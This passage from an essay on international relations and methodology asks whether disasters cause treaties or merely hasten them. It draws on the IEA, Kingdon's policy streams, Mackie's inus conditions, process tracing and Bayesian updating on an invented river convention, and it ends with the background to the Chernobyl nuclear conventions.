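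These votes matter less than they seem to, because the board usually decides by consensus and, up to 2011, the agency had never activated its formal oil-sharing system. The rule that members must belong to the OECD has probably had a larger effect. In the 1970s the OECD included all the major importers. By 2008 China was importing more than 4.2 million barrels a day, more than France and Italy combined, but it was not a member. The agency influences prices by releasing oil from its members' reserves, and these releases have less effect as a larger share of the world's demand comes from non-members.

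An early start can also help a weak agreement improve. Levy and colleagues cite the regimes for the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic Sea, all of which began with grossly inadequate measures. As states learned more, they strengthened these measures using procedures that the first agreements had set up. A disaster that brings forward a weak treaty may therefore be more valuable than its text suggests, if the members can revise it. Sometimes they cannot, as the IEA's voting rules show.

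Critics can object that this argument shows only that disasters hasten agreements, and that calling this a "cause" stretches the word. We can drop the word without losing any information and say that the embargo brought forward the creation of the IEA by perhaps five years. But then the critics' word "only" is also doubtful, because it implies that the delay would have done little harm and that the later agreement would have been much the same. Even if a delay in creating the IEA would have done little harm, the later agreement might have been different.

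A delay can do great harm even if every government was going to sign eventually, so the importance of timing does not show that some governments would have kept refusing without the disaster. That stronger claim requires evidence of a government that was still refusing just before the disaster and had no other reason to give way soon.

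## The view that a disaster and earlier preparation are both needed

A third view holds that an agreement usually needs both a disaster and earlier preparation. Without a disaster, prepared drafts tend to go unadopted, while governments that have not prepared respond to a disaster with speeches and emergency aid. When the oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, they used methods of stockpiling and sharing that Europeans had already worked out, but the United States and Japan accepted binding rules only after the oil embargo. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reached a similar conclusion after comparing the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19. It found that crises speed up the use of existing forums, legal mandates and emergency procedures, but rarely create new ones.

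### Three streams and a window

Most versions of this view borrow from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published a study in 1984 of how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government. It is natural to imagine that a government notices a problem, asks officials for solutions and picks the best one. Kingdon thought that these activities go on separately and in any order, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain. He described them as three streams:

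- The problem stream consists of conditions that policymakers have come to see as problems, perhaps because a statistic got worse, a policy failed or a disaster struck.
- The solution stream, which Kingdon called the policy stream, consists of proposals that specialists circulate and revise. A proposal survives if it is workable, affordable, compatible with the specialists' values and likely to interest elected politicians.
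- The politics stream covers who holds office, which interest groups are for or against a change, and what politicians believe the public mood to be.

A major change needs a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics to come together in a policy window, a short period in which a change that was politically impossible can pass. Attention soon moves on, and specialists may need years to make a proposal acceptable, so the proposal usually has to exist before the problem becomes prominent. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for advocates who keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

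Britain's first government-wide strategy on global health, for 2008–2013, fits this pattern. According to *Understanding how and why health is integrated into foreign policy*, specialists had discussed the idea for several years before the SARS epidemic prompted the government to act. Ministers also seem to have wanted to repair the country's reputation after the Iraq war.

Preparation may also affect whether a disaster creates an opportunity for policy change. Cairney and Zahariadis note that even a major event may not hold policymakers' attention unless it confirms a worry they already had, and that policymakers may not stay focused on a problem unless they know a solution exists.

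Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols and even a politician's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it in 1997 so that researchers could test the idea. Under his definition, quoted in Warnement (2015), *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm may follow, and the harm falls mainly on one area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Acid rain over North America would not qualify, because it had no sudden beginning. The word "potential" lets a researcher list such events without first checking whether any policy changed.

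### What changes when many states must agree

Kingdon wanted to explain how subjects get onto a single government's agenda, which is only an early step toward a law. Researchers have since applied his model in at least 65 countries and many times to the European Union, but still rarely to global policymaking.

*How Climate-Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010* (Jakobsson, 2021) is one of the exceptions. Jakobsson had to adapt several parts of the model, because a change of leadership can mean a new head of an international organisation as well as a new national government, and legislation is not usually an available solution. She also had to lower the standard of success. The subject had been under discussion since 1985, and the result in 2010 was one paragraph inviting states to cooperate on migration and displacement caused by climate change. Jakobsson counts this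 as the result of a policy window, which is reasonable for a study of agendas, but the paragraph created no legal duty. Evidence that policy windows put subjects on the UN's agenda therefore does not show that they produce treaties.

Kingdon's model also leaves out one of the markers of ripeness, a body to negotiate in, because Congress is always there. States negotiating an international agreement may have no such body, or one that meets only once a year. *Cervical cancer and the global health agenda* points out that policy windows in global health are often meetings of bodies such as the World Health Assembly.

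The largest difference between a treaty and a national law is that a treaty needs favourable politics in several countries at once. Suppose that five states can each block a treaty, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to sign at any given time. If these chances are independent, all five will be willing only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A disaster that raises each state's chance to 80 per cent raises the joint chance to about 33 per cent. If it alarms only four of the five, and the other's chance stays at 30 per cent, the joint chance is about 12 per cent. Governments influence one another, so the true difference a disaster makes is probably smaller, but a disaster that alarms many governments at once may still matter more for a treaty than for a national law.

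Solutions may not have to come first everywhere. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study of China in which proposals that the bureaucracy could not carry out through its normal routines attracted the outside attention needed to change the rules. In Kingdon's account of Washington, the same proposals would probably have failed or gone back to the specialists for years.

### The causal claim

The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained how two things can both be causes when neither is enough alone. In the main example in *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965), investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was also not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the material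 and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit. Mackie called this kind of cause an inus condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

For treaties, let D be a suitable disaster, P adequate preparation, and Y any other set of circumstances that would be enough for an agreement. The claim is that states adopt the agreement within a given period if, and only if, they have

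(D and P) or Y

where neither D nor P is sufficient alone. D is then an inus condition of the agreement, and so is P. Each matters only when the other is present.

The formula has to include Y, the other routes to an agreement, because states sometimes reach agreements without a disaster, as they did at Rio in 1992. "Both are needed" is therefore a loose statement of the view, since a disaster and preparation are both needed for only one of the routes. The view is interesting only if the other routes are rarely available, for example because compliance is costly or a powerful state objects.

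On Mackie's account, to say that a particular disaster caused a treaty is also to say that the preparation was in place and that no other sufficient set of circumstances was present at the time. Mackie allowed that a different condition might have completed the same set in the disaster's place. The view is therefore compatible with the argument that triggers are like streetcars, but it adds that without a trigger the draft will probably go unadopted.

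### Dividing the credit

Mackie's formula describes conditions that together guarantee an outcome, but preparation and disasters only make treaties more or less likely. The following table gives hypothetical probabilities that states will adopt a binding agreement within five years.

| | No preparation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **No disaster** | 2% | 10% |
| **Disaster** | 5% | 70% |

An agreement is 68 percentage points more likely with both a disaster and earlier preparation than with neither. The disaster's share of that increase depends on which factor we add first. If we start from 2 per cent and add the disaster first, it contributes 3 points and the preparation 65. If we add the preparation first, it contributes 8 points and the disaster 60. The disaster's share is thus either 4 per cent or 88 per cent, and learning more about the treaty would not settle which is right.

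Dividing the credit according to the order of events does not help, because most of it goes to whatever came last. A draft that diplomats finished before an accident would get 8 points, and the same draft finished just after it would get 65. Averaging the two orders gives 31.5 points to the disaster and 36.5 to the preparation, but 57 of the 68 points appear only when both are present, and the average splits these equally.

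The question would have an answer if the two effects added up. Suppose the chance of a treaty were 40 per cent with only a disaster, 32 per cent with only preparation, and still 2 per cent with neither and 70 per cent with both. The disaster would then add 38 points whether or not there had been preparation. So a historian who says that a disaster was "mostly" responsible for a treaty is assuming that disasters and preparation work independently, which this view denies.

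Historians can also agree on every fact but disagree about "the" cause because they are comparing different things. Mackie pointed out that the question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete, since it could be about what separates people who catch influenza from everyone else or about why only some of the people exposed to the virus become ill. Similarly, a historian who compares finished drafts will find that a disaster separates the adopted ones from the rest, while one who compares disasters will find that the ones that led to treaties differ from the others in the preparation that came before them.

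Someone deciding whether to draft a treaty does not need to know the shares. In the table, preparation raises the chance of an agreement by 65 percentage points if a disaster comes and by 8 if it does not. If the chance of a suitable disaster in the next five years is 20 per cent, and drafting does not change it, preparation raises the chance of an agreement by 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 8, or about 19 points.

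People who think disasters only set the date would expect the 10 per cent in the table to rise steeply over a longer period, as conferences and smaller accidents provided other occasions for agreement. Those who think disasters change what states will accept, regardless of earlier preparation, would expect the 5 per cent to be much higher.

### Preparation that began with an earlier disaster

The preparation for an agreement may result from earlier disasters. The United States changed its aviation security rules unusually quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but few of the ideas were new. Warnement reports Birkland's finding that the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA flight 800 in 1996 had already led to a thorough debate, so that many proposals were "on the shelf". Internationally, the IAEA guidelines that predated Chernobyl had followed the 1979 accident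 at Three Mile Island.

A claim that an agreement would have come "without the disaster" can therefore mean without the latest disaster or without any disaster of that kind. The earlier proposals would still exist in the first case, but many of them might not in the second. Records from the day before a disaster can show that an agreement was already ripe, but not that it would have become ripe if no such disasters had ever happened.

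A disaster that produces no treaty within a few years can be wrongly counted as a failure, since it may have led to the draft that states adopt after the next disaster. Warnement argues for this reason that researchers should study a series of events over decades instead of one event at a time. But disasters can also get in the way of preparation. Some research suggests that countries often hit by natural disasters spend their resources on recovery at the expense of prevention.

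The argument has limits, since almost every international organisation was shaped in some way by an earlier catastrophe, if only because the United Nations was founded after a world war. Saying that preparation came from an earlier disaster is therefore informative only when the link is documented, as when a working group's mandate cites the earlier accident. Some preparation also had no such origin, such as the peacetime research programme that led to the Antarctic Treaty.

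### Whether any result could count against it

The main objection to this view is that it fits every outcome, because its defenders can nearly always blame a failure on some missing preparation. If an agreement has five requirements and each is independently missing in 30 per cent of cases, at least one will be missing in 83 per cent of cases, including many that succeed. Research on disaster diplomacy faces the same objection.

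Chatham House regards the Covid-19 pandemic as a failure of governance, partly because the WHO lacked enforcement powers and was already weak. But the IAEA could not force governments to sign anything either, and its members adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. Chatham House also mentions disputes over the origin of the virus and competition for vaccines. Any of these explanations may be correct, but nobody tested them by predicting the outcome.

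Cairney and Zahariadis report much the same complaint about Kingdon's model, that policy windows appear as a "deus ex machina" in explanations written after the event. Loose use of the model has made the problem worse. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the main works on the model, but only 334 that went beyond a passing reference.

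The best reply is to score readiness before the outcome is known. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis suggest criteria for this in *From policy theory to application*. The solution stream is ready if at least one proposal is feasible, affordable and acceptable to the specialists and decision-makers. The politics stream is ready if a senior politician actively supports the proposal and will try to build a majority for it. For a treaty, that would have to be true in every state able to block it. They also urge researchers to study policy windows that closed without change. An earlier study by Zahariadis did this for the privatisation of British Rail, comparing the successful attempt of 1993 with six missed opportunities between 1974 and 1992.

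A test for treaties would need a list of proposed agreements, scored for ripeness on a fixed date, and a list of disasters that meet Birkland's definition, whether or not a treaty followed. Several results would refute the view:

- Disasters lead to binding agreements about as often when the agreement was unripe as when it was ripe.
- States adopt ripe agreements about as often without a disaster as with one.
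- Ripe agreements rarely pass even after a suitable disaster.
- A disaster raises the chance of an agreement by about the same amount whether or not the agreement was ripe. Both would then matter, but neither would depend on the other.

Nobody seems to have tested this view on treaties. The closest large test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared natural disasters in 85 countries from 2007 to 2011 with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. The governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, using a scale of 1 to 5. Neither the number of disasters nor their severity was associated with improvement, and the weak relationship that did appear was slightly negative. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's did not change, although both countries suffered economic losses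 far above their long-term averages.

This is good evidence that disasters are not enough to change national policy, though the scores are self-reported and many of the events were fairly small. It is weaker evidence on whether preparation determines which disasters lead to change, because the researchers did not measure how ready each country was to act. If disasters lead to change only in prepared countries, their average effect should still be clearly positive unless such countries are rare. With the invented figures above, and one country in ten prepared, a disaster would raise the chance of change by about 9 percentage points on average, which would be easy to miss in a study of 85 countries.

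Scoring ripeness in advance would still leave borderline cases. Before the oil embargo, an agreement among the importing countries had only some of the markers of ripeness. A defender of this view could count those markers as preparation, while a critic could call the agreement unripe. Unless they agree on a threshold for ripeness before looking at the outcome, both can cite the International Energy Agency as evidence.

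## How to test whether an agreement would have come anyway

Researchers cannot rerun history without a disaster to see whether an agreement would still have come. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) describes the two ways they can support a causal claim about a single event. They can look for similar real cases in which the supposed cause was absent, or imagine the same case without it and argue about what would have happened. Political scientists have worked out rules for making the second kind of argument and checking it against records from the time.

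The method is easier to learn from an invented treaty than from Chernobyl, the ozone hole or the Cuban Missile Crisis, because nobody can dispute invented facts. Suppose a river flows from a country called Upland through several others. For four years the countries on the river have had a draft convention that would require each of them to admit foreign inspectors to its dams. Upland owns most of the large dams and has refused to sign, which makes the convention pointless. Then one of Upland's dams fails, and the flood kills three thousand people in two countries. Fourteen months later all the countries on the river, including Upland, adopt the convention.

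Either the convention was coming soon and the flood only set its date, or the flood changed the outcome, because Upland would otherwise have kept refusing for decades.

### The four tests

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case against the sequence of documents, decisions and changes of position that the claim predicts. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a timeline. The timeline should describe the situation at several moments, because a researcher can't trace a change in Upland's position without knowing what it was in the month before the flood.

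Some evidence is worth much more than the rest. In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, Van Evera (1997) judged evidence by two properties of the prediction it tests. A prediction is certain if its failure would rule out the explanation, and unique if it follows from no other plausible explanation. Both properties are matters of degree, and combining high or low certainty with high or low uniqueness gives four tests.

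A hoop test checks something that must be true if the explanation is right, but that could easily be true even if it is wrong. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the crime. If he was not, he is innocent, but being there does not make him guilty. For the claim that the convention was coming soon, a hoop test is whether a draft existed before the flood. States about to adopt a convention would almost certainly have had a text, so finding that the earliest draft was written three weeks after the flood would seriously weaken the claim. Finding an older draft supports it only a little, because many drafts never become treaties. Mahoney argues that passing a difficult hoop test does lend support, so the rarer such drafts are, the more finding one helps the claim.

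In a smoking-gun test, a researcher looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way, but failing to find it proves little. Suppose Upland's archives contain a private note from the water minister, dated ten days after the flood, in which he writes that he had meant to reject the convention at the next session but no longer can after so many deaths. The note would be strong evidence that the flood changed the outcome. Its absence would reveal very little, because ministers seldom write down their reasons so plainly.

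A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, as security footage of a bank robber's face identifies the robber and clears other suspects. The closest example here might be the voting instructions that Upland's cabinet approved the day before the flood, for a session the following month. An instruction to accept the convention would show that it was coming anyway. An instruction to reject it and refuse further talks would point strongly to the flood as the cause, but would not be quite decisive, because a government can reject a text one spring and accept it the next without a disaster. Single tests this strong are rare in political science, but several weaker ones may together rule out all but one explanation.

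Most evidence is a "straw in the wind", which makes an explanation slightly more or less likely but doesn't settle the question. For example, a government that was going to block the convention for decades would probably have left a record of refusal like Upland's, but so might one that planned to sign and was holding out for better terms. Collier notes that several pieces of such evidence can together be important if they support the same explanation.

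The same statement can count as a different test depending on where the researcher finds it. If the minister cites the flood as his reason in a speech at the signing ceremony, that is only a straw in the wind, because he would probably say so whatever his real reason was. If he says it in a private note that he never expected anyone to publish, it is closer to a smoking gun.

Historians who agree on what a document says may therefore disagree about what it proves. In December 1912 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, held a warlike meeting with his military leaders, which some historians treat as a smoking gun for a plot to start a major war. Their critics reply that he often talked like that without meaning it. In another of Van Evera's examples, some historians blame the Spanish-American War of 1898 on American leaders who conspired to seize the Philippines. The leaders did not mention a conspiracy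 in their diaries and letters, but this counts against the claim only if conspirators would have written about it.

### Following each link, and looking for what is missing

An explanation usually has several links, and a researcher can test each of them. Suppose the claim is that the flood led Upland's engineers to raise their estimate of the risk, and that the new estimate changed the mind of the minister, who then had the convention signed. By Van Evera's count, a chain of three links gives six hypotheses to test, because each of the four events may be related to any later one. If the minister announced his support two days after the flood, before any engineer had reported, this version of the explanation fails.

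The researcher might then say that public anger changed the minister's mind instead. That may be right, but anyone can rescue an explanation by changing it after each failure. In *Process Tracing*, the political scientists Bennett and Checkel say that the more a researcher changes an explanation, the more important it is to derive new predictions from it and test them on evidence that wasn't used to make the change. If the minister gave way to public anger, for example, we would expect the minister's officials to have still been objecting to inspections in private.

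A cause may also leave traces away from the main sequence of events. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a trainer plans to lame a racehorse. Some nearby sheep have gone lame, and Holmes infers that the trainer practised on them. If the flood changed what Upland's government believed about dams, we would expect the government to have inspected its other dams too, including those on rivers that no other country shares. If it did nothing about them, that would suggest that it was placating its neighbours.

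Sometimes a third factor causes both the disaster and the agreement. Van Evera gives the example of mitten and snow blower sales, which rise together because winter increases both. Similarly, a boom in dam building could make a collapse more likely and also give neighbouring countries a reason to demand inspections. A convention on inspections might then follow a flood from a collapsed dam even if the flood did little to cause it.

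Missing evidence is the hardest to interpret. A researcher who finds no record of a secret deal cannot be sure there was not one, because the people who made it would have had reason to hide it. If Upland's cabinet papers are closed for thirty years, confidence in any explanation should stay limited.

One remedy is to predict, in writing, what the closed papers contain before they are released. Checkel did this in a study of how officials absorb the norms of the international organisations they work in. He made predictions from interviews and published documents, and meeting minutes released later confirmed them. *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few historians have considered making and testing explicit predictions.

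### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayesian reasoning, a way of using evidence to update the probability of rival explanations, makes the weighing explicit. The researcher first decides how likely each explanation was before seeing the evidence. Then, for each piece of evidence, the researcher asks how probable it would be if the flood changed the outcome, and how probable if the convention was coming soon. The rule is

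odds after = odds before × (probability if the flood changed the outcome ÷ probability if the convention was coming soon)

This example starts with even odds between two explanations, that the flood changed the outcome and that the convention was coming soon anyway. Upland's recorded refusal has a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.3 under the second, which multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. The draft that predates the flood has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0.9 under the second, which multiplies them by about 0.56. The final odds are about 1.48 to 1, so the probability that the flood changed the outcome is 1.48 ÷ 2.48, or about 60 per cent. The estimate rises by only ten points because the refusal favours the first explanation and the draft favours the second.

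These inputs are judgements. Nobody has counted how often governments refuse a treaty shortly before they sign it. The result changes a good deal with small disagreements about them:

| Change to the inputs | Probability that the flood changed the outcome |
|---|---|
| No change | 60% |
| Governments about to sign often refuse first (0.5, not 0.3) | 47% |
| Governments about to sign rarely refuse first (0.1, not 0.3) | 82% |
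| Blocked treaties usually have drafts too (0.9, not 0.5) | 73% |
| Blocked treaties seldom have drafts (0.2, not 0.5) | 37% |
| The starting probability is 25%, not 50% | 33% |
| The starting probability is 75%, not 50% | 82% |

A result of 60 per cent is therefore compatible with either view, and reporting it as a finding would be misleading. The calculation is more useful for finding where historians disagree. Two who arrive at 47 and 82 per cent may disagree only about how often governments refuse a treaty as a bargaining tactic, which they could check by looking at other negotiations.

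Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true. If the researcher finds Upland's refusal in the minutes, an ambassador's cable and a newspaper, and counts it three times, the result rises from 60 to 91 per cent, even though all three sources describe the same speech. The refusal and the draft are not fully independent either, because a draft had to exist before Upland could refuse it.

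An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) notes that the four tests draw on Bayesian logic only informally, but they are easy to express as probabilities. If the evidence in a hoop test has a probability of 0.98 when the explanation is true and 0.6 when it is false, then, from even odds, passing raises the explanation's probability to 62 per cent and failing lowers it to 5. For a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02, finding it raises the explanation's probability to 94 per cent, while not finding it lowers it only to 42. No result reaches 0 or 100 per cent, and Bennett and Checkel warn against complete confidence, partly because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

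### Rules for imagining the flood away

Critics of counterfactual history complain that people imagine whichever alternative suits their argument. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up rules in 1996 to prevent this. Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) revised and extended them.

The most important rule is to change as little of history as possible. We could remove the flood by supposing that the storm turned north and the dam held, or that Upland had strict safety laws and had built a better dam. Changing the storm's path is better because it leaves everything else as it was. An Upland with strict safety laws would have had different politicians and engineers, and might have welcomed inspectors years earlier. The less likely the real event was, the easier it is to imagine history without it, so removing a freak storm makes a better counterfactual than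 removing the collapse of a dam that had been crumbling for years.

The imagined history must also be consistent with the facts used to draw conclusions from it, a requirement that philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that people would have developed other technologies, including the car. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible. Similarly, if Upland's opposition party won the next election because of the flood, someone who imagines the river without the flood can't assume that the party still won.

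Even if the dam was bound to fail, its failure could still have caused the convention. Fearon argues that an event can be a cause even when earlier causes made it inevitable. The objection matters only if removing the event would also have changed something else that affected the outcome. If the dam could have held only in a country with different laws, the critic needs to show how those laws would have affected the convention.

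The claim should also specify which agreement would have come and by when. Too much detail makes it almost certainly false, though, because every step has to go as imagined. If the claim depends on five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence is about 33 per cent likely. For the same reason, confidence should fall as the sequence gets further from the date of the disaster.

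Plans that people made at the time can help keep an account of what would have happened without the disaster realistic. If Upland's cabinet discussed accepting inspections a month before the flood and nearly agreed, it is plausible that it would have agreed later without the flood. If nobody in the government had ever suggested inspections, the researcher has to explain where the idea would have come from. An option may be missing from the records because everyone knew it was hopeless or because the papers are lost.

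The last rule is to allow for another trigger, which was the point of Bundy's streetcar remark. Levy calls later events that return history to its original course "redirecting counterfactuals." A researcher who removes the flood and assumes that nothing else would have happened on the river has already assumed that the agreement depended on the flood.

These rules do not bias the test towards finding that chance events matter. Frank Harvey applied similar rules to the American presidential election of 2000, which Al Gore could easily have won, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too as president.

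### One scale from hastening to causing

"Coming soon" and "refusing for decades" are two ends of one scale, the yearly chance of adoption without the flood. Let p be the chance that, without the flood, the states would have adopted the convention in any given year if they had not already done so. This includes every other route to adoption, such as a later disaster, an anniversary conference or a new government in Upland. The chance of adoption within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

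| Yearly chance without the flood | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | almost 100% | 5 years |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% | 20 years |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% | 100 years |

If the states had a 20 per cent chance each year of agreeing without the flood, most people would say that the flood only hastened the convention. Most would say that the flood caused it if the chance were 1 per cent, although the states would still have agreed in about a century on average. No clear cutoff between these figures separates hastening from causing.

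The answer also depends on the time horizon. If the chance of agreement was 5 per cent a year, the convention would probably not have come within ten years but almost certainly would have within fifty. A historian who thinks in half-centuries will therefore conclude far more often than an official planning for the next three years that a disaster only set the date, even if they agree on every fact about the river. It is best to choose the horizon before looking at the records, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that gives the answer you expected.

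We can restate the earlier result as the chance that the convention would have come within ten years without the flood. Suppose that "coming soon" means a 20 per cent chance of agreement each year, and "changed the outcome" means a 1 per cent chance. Over ten years, these give chances of 89.3 and 9.6 per cent. If "changed the outcome" has a probability of 60 per cent, the overall chance is 0.6 × 9.6 + 0.4 × 89.3, or about 41 per cent. This figure is probably more useful than a verdict on whether the flood was "the cause".

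The longer the draft has gone without adoption, the lower its yearly chance of adoption is likely to have been. If that chance had been 20 per cent, the draft would have had a 41 per cent chance of going four years without adoption, compared with 96 per cent if the yearly chance had been 1 per cent. If a researcher first considers the two rates equally likely, four years of delay alone would raise the probability of the 1 per cent rate to 70 per cent. A long delay can therefore be a sign that something was blocking the draft. The delay and Upland's refusal are partly the same evidence, though, so a careful researcher would not count both in full.

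The yearly chance of adoption need not stay constant. It could rise as more governments come to support the draft, or fall as its drafters retire. If it began at 20 per cent and halved every year, the chance of adoption within ten years would be about 35 per cent, rather than the 89 per cent that a constant chance would give, and it would barely rise after that. So a draft that was close to adoption when the disaster struck might still never have been adopted without it.

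### One disaster and several proposals

A second river with the same governments and no flood is hard to find for comparison. But a single disaster often affects several proposals at once, and Collier notes that researchers can turn one case into several by examining its parts separately.

Suppose the river's states were considering four proposals when the dam failed. They had drafted two of them, a flood-warning system that nobody opposed and the inspections that Upland refused. The two without drafts were a compensation fund, which had no known opponent, and a ban on high dams in earthquake zones, which Upland rejected. Public attention, the season and the governments in office were the same for all four, so these factors cannot explain why one succeeded and another failed.

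If the states adopt only the warning system, the flood may have done no more than set the date for a measure that was already drafted and unopposed. The researcher would still have to ask why the draft had been waiting for years. If the states also adopt inspections, the flood probably overcame Upland's refusal, but only on a measure that already had a text. If they negotiate a compensation fund from nothing within a year, that would be evidence that disasters can produce agreements without much preparation.

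The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the reasons some proposals are further along than others may also affect whether they pass. The warning system may have had a draft because it was cheap, and its low cost could also explain why it passed. As Fearon explains, when an unexamined cause is correlated with the one under study, the researcher credits its effects to the wrong cause. Second, the flood was not equally relevant to all four proposals, since it provided no new information about earthquakes.

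The four outcomes are also not independent. Upland might accept inspections on condition that its neighbours drop the compensation fund. Counting this as one success and one failure would be misleading, because the negotiators traded one for the other. The minutes should show whether they made such a trade.

### Hindsight, memoirs and forgotten failures

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was likely all along. The psychologist Fischhoff gave people a passage about Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and asked them to judge the chances of several possible outcomes. Those who had heard that a particular outcome occurred rated it more probable than did people who didn't know the result.

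For treaties, this bias favours the view that disasters only set dates. Once the convention exists, the old draft looks like the first step in steady progress towards it, and Upland's refusal looks like a temporary difficulty. Levy reports that working through alternative histories reduces the bias somewhat. Forecasts from before the disaster are a better safeguard. If the chair of the talks wrote in the month before the flood that he expected no progress for ten years, later events could not have influenced his forecast. For an obscure treaty, a researcher could also give the files from before the disaster to someone who does not know whether the treaty was ever adopted, and ask them to estimate how likely adoption was.

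Memoirs have the same problem, and the people who write them also have reputations to protect. A diplomat who spent ten years on the draft may prefer to believe that it would have passed on its merits, and a minister who gave way may prefer to believe that the deaths mattered more to the decision than the opinion polls. Both may be sincere, but we would expect similar accounts whichever explanation was true, so they are weak evidence for either. Voting instructions and internal objections are usually better evidence because officials had to act on them at the time.

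The most serious bias comes from studying only the disasters that led to treaties. Suppose a researcher collects ten such treaties and finds that nine had drafts beforehand. These ten cases can't show whether the drafts mattered, because that also depends on how often drafts existed before comparable disasters that produced no treaty. Suppose there were forty comparable disasters in all. If drafts existed before 36 of them, treaties followed 9 of the 36 disasters with a draft and 1 of the 4 without, which is 25 per cent in both groups, so the drafts made no difference. If drafts existed before only 12, treaties followed 75 per cent of the disasters with a draft and about 4 per cent of those without.

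Sekhon recommends comparing probabilities in this way, and shows how it can reverse a conclusion. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped cause social revolutions, and the political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised the claim using additional cases. Sekhon finds that the criticism succeeds if the claim is that a threat always causes revolution, but that Geddes's own data support Skocpol if the claim is only that a threat makes revolution more likely.

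Fearon partly defends studying successes because a good case study compares what happened with what else could have happened in the same place. He does not think this justifies the practice, particularly as most researchers do it without noticing. Such comparisons also give no way to estimate how often a draft agreement and a disaster together fail to produce an agreement.

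## Chernobyl and the nuclear accident conventions

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could briefly supply electricity during a power cut. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. The reactor's power surged, and explosions destroyed the core. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a study by the US General Accounting Office (Congress's audit agency), reports that the IAEA received no official notice for two days. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe.

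Whether the agency's members would have adopted the two conventions of September 1986 without the accident depends on how far they had got before it and why they had stopped there.

### What existed before the accident

From 1959 the IAEA had a plan for helping members after radiation accidents. In 1963 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an agreement with the agency on mutual assistance, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements that other neighbouring countries could copy. Watanabe records that several European countries signed bilateral agreements on notification and assistance from 1977. None of these arrangements bound all of the agency's members.

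In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and other countries were in no danger, but the accident shifted the IAEA's focus from how companies designed and built plants to how staff ran them. The agency began sending expert teams to review plants at governments' invitation, and in 1983 it started a voluntary system for sharing reports of incidents.

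Austria told the IAEA's 1979 General Conference that the agency's work would be incomplete without more attention to cross-border effects. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that Austria's expert recalled this statement during that year's treaty talks. At the agency's 1981 conference, another delegation hoped that studies of emergencies would soon lead to procedures for mutual assistance.

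In February 1982 the agency's Board of Governors asked for a group of experts to study the best way to provide such assistance. The group recommended terms that neighbouring countries could use as a model, or that two governments could quickly accept after an accident. These became the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Another group met in May 1984 to work on warnings, and the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) followed in January 1985.

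On the day before Chernobyl, both subjects therefore scored well on the markers of ripeness. Negotiators had texts to start from and an agency to meet in. Experts had agreed in 1982 that an accident near a border could seriously affect a neighbouring country. Compliance would require little beyond someone to answer the telephone at any hour and a list of available experts and equipment. No government is known to have been determined to block a treaty, yet nobody seems to have been negotiating one.

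### The American attempt of 1981–84

From 1981 to 1984 the United States tried to persuade other governments to negotiate a worldwide convention on emergency response to nuclear accidents. According to the GAO, some were not ready to commit and were content with the 1984 guidelines. Many thought a convention would intrude on matters of national jurisdiction, such as nuclear safety regulation.

This is the best evidence that binding treaties were not already on their way. It makes the guidelines look more like something governments had agreed to instead of a convention than a step towards one. Their wording supports this reading. The IAEA's assistance guidelines state that using them does not oblige any state to request, accept, offer or provide help. The notification guidelines are addressed to neighbouring states that may wish to make arrangements with each other.

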